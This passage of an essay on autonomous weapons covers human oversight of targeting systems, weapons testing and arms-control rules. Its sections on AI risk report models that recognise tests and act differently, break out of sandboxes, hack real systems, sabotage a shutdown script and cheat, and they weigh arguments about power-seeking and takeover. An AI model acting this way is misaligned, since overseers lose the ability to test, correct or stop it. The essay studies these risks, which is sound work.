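This deference was greatest among people with some background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. When the adviser was an algorithm, people at the bottom of the index switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with some background 25 per cent and those at the top 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. An officer who has taken a short course on a targeting system might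 therefore be more likely to defer to it than one who has taken none.

The fall among those who knew most about AI is less certain than the rise, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI fully correctly. I would also be wary of the word "bias", because the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin, and someone that unsure of an answer has good reason to take advice.

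More worryingly, participants who heard that the algorithm had been extensively tested switched only about 1.7 percentage points more often than those who heard that it was still being tested. If officers behave the same way, a warning label on an unproven system will do very little. Officers may behave differently, because the participants were members of the public playing a game. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this should make little difference for a simple identification task, which junior personnel would do in any case, but the participants also didn't risk losing a ship if they were wrong.

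### How a veto becomes a formality

The most obvious problem is that human supervisors have little time. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery each had about a minute to decide, and faster missiles or a swarm of drones would leave less. A person who has five seconds to stop an attack can't assess it, and can only decide whether to trust the machine in general.

A large number of targets has the same effect even when no single target is urgent. Suppose five officers, each working 12 hours a day, review everything a program proposes. With 500 proposals a day, they can spend about seven minutes on each. If a better program proposes 5,000, they have 43 seconds, about twice the 20 seconds an officer reported spending on each name from Lavender. The army could add reviewers, but it may have bought the software to reduce the number of people it needs.

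If a person has to approve each attack, a backlog of unreviewed targets delays attacks, and commanders will press the reviewers to hurry. If a person can only veto attacks, the ones nobody has time to review go ahead.

An enemy can use a radio jammer to stop a drone that needs an explicit "yes" before it attacks. A drone that attacks unless it receives a "no" keeps working when jammed, but its operator can no longer veto an attack. Armies therefore have a strong reason to choose the second design, or to remove the radio link altogether, as the makers of the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia apparently did. A person cannot control a drone that cannot receive messages, even if the law requires human control.

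Human review sometimes works. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also knew the system well enough to distrust it. He stopped the error from going any further, but it isn't certain that he prevented a war, because other people would have had to act on a warning from him before anyone fired.

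Petrov had minutes rather than seconds to judge one alarm rather than thousands, and he had a second source of evidence. An army could create similar conditions by having a separate team check a target using different sensors, and by holding fire by default whenever the two assessments disagree. The check would take time, so it makes most sense for planned strikes on buildings, where an hour's delay usually matters little, and much less sense for a ship under missile attack.

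### Checking values instead of facts

All of these supervisors were looking for a factual mistake. Somebody with the right display could find out whether the aircraft was climbing. But a system with the wrong values might identify every target correctly and still recommend strikes that kill too many people, or too many of one group.

A bias against one group shows up only across many recommendations, so an auditor would have to examine them together. The model in the earlier example favours one group over another in 62 out of 100 otherwise equal choices. The auditor would need about 135 pairs of cases that differed only in who would die to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that preference at the usual level of statistical significance. Testing them would take a few days. The auditor should also repeat the questions, because models often give different answers to the same prompt.

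Supervising a system's values is feasible, but it is more like a financial audit than having an officer approve each strike. The army must decide beforehand what pattern of decisions would be correct and let someone see the records. The audit also assumes that the model responds to test cases as it would to real ones.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Testing before use avoids the pressure of combat, but it has trouble with rare failures. Suppose that a weapon wrongly attacks somebody in a fraction p of the situations it meets. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a single failure is

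(1 − p)ⁿ

A weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without failing. So if a weapon completes 3,000 trials without failing, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but they cannot say that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of trials, if none of them fail, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

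Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how often the weapon has to decide whether to fire. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, and Patriot batteries shot down two of them, or one in 20,500. At that rate, a test with 3,000 friendly flights would have had an 86 per cent chance of revealing no failures. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of opportunities for a mistake, so that even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

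Counting trials can also exaggerate what a test has shown. If engineers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the software does much the same thing each time a scenario is repeated, they have something closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. Trials run before a major software update also count for less, because they tested a different program.

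Engineers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. They can look for the hardest cases, test each component separately, and run millions of simulated engagements, although a simulation reveals only the problems that its makers have represented in it. But the army took Patriot to war with a fault that tests had already found. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but the software upgrades did not fully address the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. Exercises had also exposed the poor performance of the identification signals.

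### When the enemy sets the questions

The arithmetic above holds only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. Some differences are unintended. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which most radar objects would be hostile. In Iraq, its crews dealt with nine ballistic missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties.

An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for situations in which the weapon fails. A pattern of shadows may confuse a car's software once in a million miles, but nobody is trying to recreate it. If a soldier finds that a certain tarpaulin makes a tank look like a bus, every tank will soon have one. A failure that occurred once in a million random trials could then occur in most attacks, because the trials measured only how often it happened by chance.

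An enemy that disguises itself as civilian can endanger real civilians even when it is trying only to protect itself. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs pointed out that an aircraft attacking the Vincennes might well have flown in a civilian air corridor or sent a civilian signal as camouflage. Once an enemy does that, a navy has to choose between missing some attackers and treating signs of civilian status as weaker evidence. The second choice leaves real civilians less protected, and no test from before the war would have measured the added risk.

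### Models that recognise a test

A general-purpose language model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Developers reward good behaviour in training, mostly in artificial situations, so a model could learn to be careful in situations that look artificial. The 20 models in Chupilkin's experiment became much less willing to go to war when told that someone was testing their values, and a capable model may work that out without being told.

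Recent models often consider that they might be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, covers tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. In the worst case, a model would misbehave only when this possibility did not occur to it. At that rate, only 120 of 3,000 trials without misbehaviour would be informative, and the upper limit on the model's failure rate in use would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40. Considering the possibility of a test is not the same as believing in it, so this calculation probably overstates how much information is lost, though nobody knows by how much.

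Anthropic tested the released version of Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The improvement might therefore reflect better priorities or a greater ability to recognise tests. Opus 5.5, a recent Claude model that expressed suspicion less often, had almost the same rate, 3.3 per cent, which is some reason to think that suspicion does not explain all of the improvement.

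AI systems have also mistaken a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to other organisations. The models were taking part in hacking exercises, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar, so they should not be counted as 481 million passed tests.

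This second mistake, taking a real war for an exercise, may be the more dangerous one for an army. Models have readily launched nuclear weapons in board games, and a real order to plan an attack may look much like the start of a war game. More realistic tests would help with models that behave well only when tested, but not with a model that makes this mistake. Training a model on increasingly realistic exercises could make the mistake more likely.

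### A low risk, for now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses several layers of evidence to argue that the company's models are safe enough. It says the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment that appears across many situations without anyone noticing is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the report rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". For misalignment that is already known or appears only in some situations, the rating is mostly "likely". The safeguards are therefore least reassuring in the case that matters most here, a system whose wrong values have escaped every test. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

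Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

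METR's review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic let the review come out even though it was critical, which makes the criticism more credible. METR's agreement that the risk was low also deserves some weight, since METR had no obvious reason to be lenient.

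A judgement that relies on a system's limited capability stops being valid as that capability grows. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The AI Security Institute found that, more generally, the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

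METR's reassurance also applies less well to armies than to software companies. A model with limited capabilities would struggle to obtain weapons, money or access to other people's computers by itself, but an army that puts it in charge of choosing targets has already given it weapons.

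## Could a powerful AI with the wrong values turn weapons into a catastrophe?

Automated weapons could kill a very large number of people without having any values, for instance if two countries' defences triggered each other. The more famous fear is that a highly capable system could pursue an aim of its own and kill people because they are in its way. That fear rests on a philosophical argument in which critics have found serious gaps.

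### How indifference could kill

In March 2008 Arkin ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he had discussed chess machines instead. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who spoke at the same meeting, replied that chess machines could be dangerous too. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains that a robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. More computing power would help it win more games, so it also has a reason to break into other computers. Unless its designers gave it some other goal, it would have no reason to avoid hurting people.

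*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include surviving, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and gaining resources.

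Together, the two claims support an argument for danger:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. So a very capable system may have a goal that gives no weight to human life.
3. Staying switched on, keeping its goal and gaining resources would help it achieve almost any goal.
4. It is therefore likely to pursue these things.
5. People could switch it off or change its goal, and they use resources that it could use instead.
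6. So it is likely to harm people whenever that helps and nobody can stop it.

Bostrom imagines a system whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for years because that produced more digits, then turn against them as soon as it expected to produce more without them.

An AI weapon could cause a catastrophe even if it doesn't treat civilian deaths as a gain. If it simply gives those deaths no weight, its threshold for firing falls to zero, and it will fire at anyone who has the slightest chance of being a combatant.

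The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for jumping from this claim to the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom did think in 2012 that a system with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. So far this looks wrong. The most capable systems have learned a great deal about what people value from an enormous amount of human writing, though this doesn't mean they will act on those values.

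### Would a cleverer system see that killing people is wrong?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a system would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that this includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. But the orthogonality thesis, they say, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep deciding which battles are worth fighting.

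Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that is superhuman at the board game Go. In the usual story, the program can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no good reason why its thinking would be limited in this way.

The best reply comes from Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. An agent that considers changing its goal has to judge the change by its present goal. A system whose goal is to make paperclips would switch to caring about ecosystems only if that would lead to more paperclips, which it usually wouldn't. There are unusual exceptions, such as a stronger AI threatening to destroy every paperclip unless the system changes its goal. Otherwise, the system could understand every step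 of an ethical argument and still keep its goal.

Häggström has the stronger argument in this exchange, since many people who organised massacres were intelligent and able to think about ethics. But his reply assumes a system with one clear final goal, which does not obviously describe a language model whose choices change with the task. He also does not settle whether there are objective moral facts that might motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind.

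Another objection is to the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, point out that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue any goal it has. In a comment on the paper, a reader of the forum LessWrong answered that developers will probably build systems that protect their goals anyway, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. If so, the danger comes from how people build AI rather than from the nature of rationality.

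Müller and Cannon are less reassuring about weapons than about superintelligence. They accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. Armies mostly want this kind of intelligence in their machines, since few generals would want a weapon that can question whether the war is worth fighting.

### Would it seek power?

Philosophers who reject the convergence argument mainly object that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would serve its goals. Money would help most people achieve their goals, for example, but few rob banks to get it.

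In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with random desires, and asks whether some choices are still more likely than others. He finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and allow more choices later.

Two small examples show where the last two biases come from. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change her desires and be certain to get *a*. Random desires are equally likely to favour any of these three outcomes, and two of them involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them two times in three. Now suppose ten different prizes come up one at a time, and the game ends when she takes one. The first one offered is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten.

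An AI that tends to keep its options open may still risk its own destruction. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so random desires may well favour it. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. The three biases he does find may make a choice more likely than its alternatives but still unlikely, and he concludes that they give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

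Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that predicting catastrophe requires a much stronger premise than Bostrom's, namely that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned but not dangerous.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems in 2021. They define the power an agent has in a state s as

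Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values future rewards. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, states that lead to more options give an agent more power. Shutdown leads to no further options. Suppose an agent could end up permanently in any of six states, one of them shutdown. If we shuffled the rewards randomly among the six, shutdown would have the highest reward only one time in six.

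Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it predicts anything. Engineers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The same counting argument would then imply that most agents would enter that network and stay, so the danger would be easy to remove. He also points out that training doesn't assign rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of those four options are terrible, but that doesn't make a decent person 75 per cent likely to choose one of them.

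This is a good answer to the theorems, but Thorstad is less convincing about real systems. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it would do. OpenAI's o3 disavowed cheating and cheated anyway, and GPT-4o bombed civilians in some of Drinkall's simulated wars.

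In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would soon shut the computer down. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the script even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran a similar test and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the model was probably trying to finish its task, as Omohundro's chess robot would, rather than trying to survive for its own sake.

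But an army wants its drones to survive attacks, keep operating when the radio fails and deny ground to the enemy, and its engineers will reward them for doing so. Training would therefore give an armed system some of the aims on Bostrom's list, whatever the theorems show. The system would then probably resist enemy interference. It wouldn't necessarily resist its own side, but if it had learned to ignore suspicious orders to stop, it could mistake a real one for an enemy trick.

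### Would training a model to kill spoil its other values?

Armies may fine-tune general-purpose models on military examples. There is good evidence that training a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour far outside that subject.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and got code with an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some said that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported rates of up to 50 per cent with newer models.

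*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in the control conditions, where the training examples contained either secure code or insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would hide a flaw in someone's program.

Later research broadly supports this explanation. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers found that a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters grew stronger in models with this problem. Training such a model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored it almost completely. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* puts more weight on the erosion of earlier safety training. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned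 in other ways, but that this wider misalignment largely stopped when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable in that setting.

None of these experiments trained a model on lawful targeting, so it is unknown whether the results for insecure code carry over to military use. The controls give some reason for optimism. If an officer asks for help with a lawful strike and the answer openly weighs the expected civilian deaths, the example looks more like the educational code than the code that deceived the user. A model could learn from such examples that killing is sometimes permissible without coming to see itself as malicious.

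Records of past strikes could be worse training material. The planners in Iraq saw children on a roof and then reclassified the house as a weapons factory. Their file looks competent but conceals a harm, much like the insecure code. A model trained on many such files might learn deceit along with targeting. An army could check for this fairly cheaply by fine-tuning separate copies of a model on honest strike files, misleading strike files and ordinary office documents, then asking all the copies questions unrelated to war.

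### Machines that set each other off

On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent, though they recovered most of the loss within minutes. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, fears a military equivalent that he calls a "flash war", in which each side's machines react to the other's and the fighting spreads before anyone understands how it began. Independent Australia's *AI warfare accelerating beyond human control* raises the same possibility.

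Suppose two fleets face each other, each with software that answers any attack within ten seconds. If each reply is 1.5 times as large as the attack that provoked it, one stray missile will lead to a salvo of about 130 missiles within two minutes. If each reply is only 0.8 times as large, the exchange will die out after about five missiles in total.

Restraint by one side may not be enough to prevent escalation. If one fleet answers each attack with half the force it received and the other answers with two and a half times as much, the exchange still grows by a quarter with each full round, because 0.5 × 2.5 is 1.25. Neither commander can calculate this in advance, since the other side's multiplier is secret, so two systems that each passed every test could still cause a disaster when they face each other.

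A flash war needs opposing forces with automated retaliation, weapons that can strike quickly, and no way to pause, but the AI systems involved don't need to have any values. In 2010, a five-second automatic halt in one futures market helped stop the fall in prices, but no one has the authority to halt two hostile navies.

Physical limits make the worst version less likely. Missiles often take minutes to arrive, which gives people some time to react, and ships carry a limited number of missiles. A flash war between conventional forces might kill thousands of people. To kill millions, it would probably have to involve nuclear weapons, which leaders still control. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that the United States and China issued a joint statement in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch them. But a leader who has just lost a fleet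 in ten minutes would be deciding in a hurry whether to launch, perhaps with advice from a model like the ones that readily escalated in Payne's games.

### One fault in every copy

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then airlines had grounded flights and hospitals had cancelled appointments. The failure spread so widely because every machine ran the same software, even though no one had attacked anything and the software had no aims.

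Weapons could fail in the same way. An update might make every drone in an army misread the signal that marks friendly vehicles, or a rare navigation error might send them all to the wrong place on the same night. An enemy who broke into the update system could cause such a fault deliberately. Many people would die only if the fault affected many armed weapons at once and did its damage before anyone could recall them.

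The number of weapons limits the damage. If 50,000 small, single-use drones each killed two people, 100,000 people would die. That would be one of the worst military disasters in history, but it would not threaten humanity's survival. A fault in a nuclear warning system would be much more dangerous, even though it might involve only one copy of the system.

Engineers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a few machines first, keeping different versions in service and arming only part of a force at a time. These measures cost money and make the force somewhat less efficient, so an army at war may skip them.

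### A system that takes control of weapons

The remaining route to catastrophe is the only one that requires an AI with goals. A general-purpose system would need priorities that differ badly from its users' and that persist through training and testing. It would also have to be able to make long-term plans and have control of weapons that obey digital commands, and people would have to be unable to cut it off in time.

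A powerful AI might gain control of weapons by hacking into military networks. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) describes how two experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a sealed test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents were reportedly trying to cheat on a test rather than acquire weapons, and military networks should be harder to enter. An AI would need much less skill if an army had already put it in charge of drones.

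Many things have to go wrong in a row. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose argument Thorstad examines, lists six steps:

1. It becomes possible to build powerful systems that act on plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive.
4. Some of the unsafe ones seek power over people.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost control.
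6. This is a catastrophe.

If each step had a 60 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of the whole chain would be just under 5 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 was about 5 per cent by 2070, and he later raised it to more than 10 per cent. These figures are subjective judgements, and Thorstad would give the fourth step a far lower chance. The first two steps look much more likely now than in 2021.

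A smaller disaster needs fewer steps. Even without any plan to take over the world, a system that ran one country's drones and undervalued the people of another could kill a great many of them before its operators stopped it, especially if the operators did not object to the killing.

### Reasons to doubt a catastrophe

Today's autonomous drones are far too simple to have goals of their own. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, blames the deaths in Zaporizhzhia on a miscalculated flight path. The drone's computer could not run a large language model, let alone plan to act against its makers. More drones of this kind would cause more accidents and deaths, but would not make a machine rebellion more likely. Muir (2026), in *Forget the Terminator*, also rejects the film image of robots suddenly becoming sentient, and thinks the gradual spread of AI weapons is more dangerous.

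This is true of drones but not of the software that may direct them. A model in a data centre has no such limit on its size, and armies already use models like this to rank targets. Jamming would cut the model's link to some of the drones, which would protect people from a rogue system but also stop its operators from calling those drones back.

Some sceptics reject the idea that machines would struggle to survive. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that this idea wrongly treats AI like an evolved organism. Living things want to survive because their ancestors did, whereas a properly designed system has conditional goals that people control from outside. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on evolution, since his chess robot protects itself only to play chess. Calling a system "properly designed" also assumes that most of the problem has already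 been solved. The sceptics do establish that resistance to shutdown isn't inevitable, and the DeepMind test supports them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a system's power depends on what people let it control, as well as on its capability. Even a very capable system could do little harm until people put it in charge of something important, and it would first have to work reliably in less important tasks. Limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes would help people keep control of such systems. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, and they would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than build policy around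 one.

Much of this is sensible, and it explains why even capable chatbots have not taken over power stations. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and their reasoning is weakest in war. The Israeli army reportedly relied on Lavender after only a brief check, and the US Army took Patriot to war with a known fault. A government that thinks it is losing a war may hand power to an AI system before looking for proof that it is reliable.

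Weapons may add more to the danger from a moderately capable AI than from a superintelligence. A system able to outwit the world's armies could presumably design a virus, sabotage power grids or pay people to do what it wanted, so keeping it away from missiles wouldn't make anyone safe. Weapons would not be especially useful to it either, because drones need people to charge, repair and reload them, and a robot army would soon stop working if it killed its mechanics. A moderately capable system might be unable to design a virus but could do terrible damage with weapons that somebody had already given it.

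Some critics think that talk of catastrophe distracts from the civilians armies are killing now. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues for new rules by pointing to people who have already been killed. Thorstad argues more generally that if the arguments for future catastrophe are weak, poverty, global health and climate change deserve relatively more attention.

Counting present deaths, though, weakens the campaigners' case against autonomous weapons. Leaving aside mines, the publicly reported deaths from drones that attacked without an operator come to three civilians and perhaps a couple of soldiers, while ordinary bombs and shells have killed many thousands. Anyone who cares only about current harm should worry mainly about target lists, casualty limits and artillery.

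Small probabilities do not settle the matter either. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of effort. At 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is ten deaths. Nobody has the evidence to tell those two probabilities apart, so the calculation can support almost any conclusion. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument but still think the danger is worth investigating because so much would be lost if they were wrong.

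The two concerns also compete less than the critics suggest. Overton (2026) treats them as one problem in *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*. He writes for Action on Armed Violence, a charity that records civilian casualties from explosive weapons. If investigators found out why a targeting program had labelled rescue workers as militants, they might save some rescue workers, and they would also learn something about how to find a wrong priority in a system much more capable than Lavender.

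## What rules limit machines that decide to kill?

Apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war limits them, as do governments' own policies and, in a few cases, a software company's terms of sale. In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. They agreed only to draft a text and settle its legal force later.

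Most of these rules restrict how much people may delegate to a machine. Few of them concern the priorities the machine has.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Part of the concern it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Everyone fighting a war | The harm done when software treats lives wrongly |
| Legal review of new weapons | More than 170 states | Faulty programming or training |
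| The Red Cross's proposed bans | Nobody yet | Delegation, and systems too complex to predict |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Delegation, and faulty programming or training |
| AI companies' terms | Customers who accept them | Delegation |
| Nuclear pledges | Seven governments, by their word only | Delegation where an error could do the most harm |

### The law that already applies

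The law of war forbids attacks on civilians whether a soldier or a drone carries them out. It sets no standard for the software itself. A commander who relies on a program that gives too little weight to civilian lives may break the law, but only through the attacks that result.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review is the only existing duty that could expose a bad program before anyone dies. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) stresses that the review is a legal obligation for many states, not just good practice. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the treaty, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

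Article 36 does not explain how a state should review a weapon or require it to share the results, as the Russian Federation (2026) points out in a June 2026 paper. Russia considers this an advantage because it lets each country allow for its own circumstances. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, Russia says it conducts these reviews under its national procedures. Outsiders cannot find out whether Russian lawyers reviewed the type of drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, or what they concluded.

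### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, for a restricted time and in a restricted area where there are no civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off.

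Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for much the same bans in November 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Türk wanted to prohibit weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". The words "in practice" would matter for a drone that officially targets trucks but always kills the drivers.

The proposal would make the reported swarm near Bakhmut illegal because it hunted soldiers. The ban on targeting people might not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was looking for propane tanks, but the proposal's limits would, because its operators sent it into a city. A Phalanx gun firing at missiles far out at sea would remain legal, as would Lavender, since an officer approved each name, and a language model that ranks targets for a general. Even if every country signed, the ban would barely affect the systems most likely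 to have learned to value some lives over others.

A ban on targeting people also applies no matter how few mistakes a machine makes. People who accept the dignity argument will think this is right, but those who expect machines to make fewer mistakes than soldiers will think the ban leads to more deaths.

#### Could anyone enforce a ban?

Critics have long argued that nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman wrote in 2013 that autonomy would arrive in small steps, which would make it hard to say when a weapon had become autonomous. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting. A government that promised to keep that setting off could turn it on the day a war began. The wreckage of a Kargu-2 drone in Libya could not show whether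 a person or the drone's software had chosen its target.

This objection is strong but incomplete. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned a good deal from missing antennas and unencrypted code. A treaty could require weapons to keep a record of who authorised each attack, though an army that planned to cheat could encrypt or falsify it. Much of the law of war has no inspectors. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, without setting up inspections, and armies have largely kept to the ban. But blinding lasers were never as useful as a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio.

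The other common objection is that a ban would favour states that ignore it. The history of the mine ban supports this. Russia never joined, and after it invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they wanted mines to defend their borders. A country facing infantry attacks under heavy jamming would also give up something valuable if it renounced autonomous drones that attack people. Supporters can answer that a treaty makes a weapon harder to buy and sell even if some states don't join. But this would work less well for a drone whose computer is a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars than it did for mines, which come from arms factories.

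These objections are stronger against a total ban than against narrower rules. For example, an army loses little by agreeing not to send autonomous drones into crowded cities, even if its enemy doesn't do the same.

### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate agreements called protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. An expert group under the convention had discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade before the review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026.

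In September the group agreed on elements for a future agreement, including a working description of the weapons. The chair explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose. A drone that can find and attack targets on its own would therefore be covered even if its operators always flew it by hand. Like the Pentagon's directive, the description leaves out weapons that attack a specific group of targets chosen by people, but covers those that are given only a category of target.

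Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, accepted the report but said that the group's work should not lead to a binding agreement. It added that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. An outside investigator would most want these records after a mistake like Lavender's mislabelling of rescue workers.

#### Who wanted a treaty

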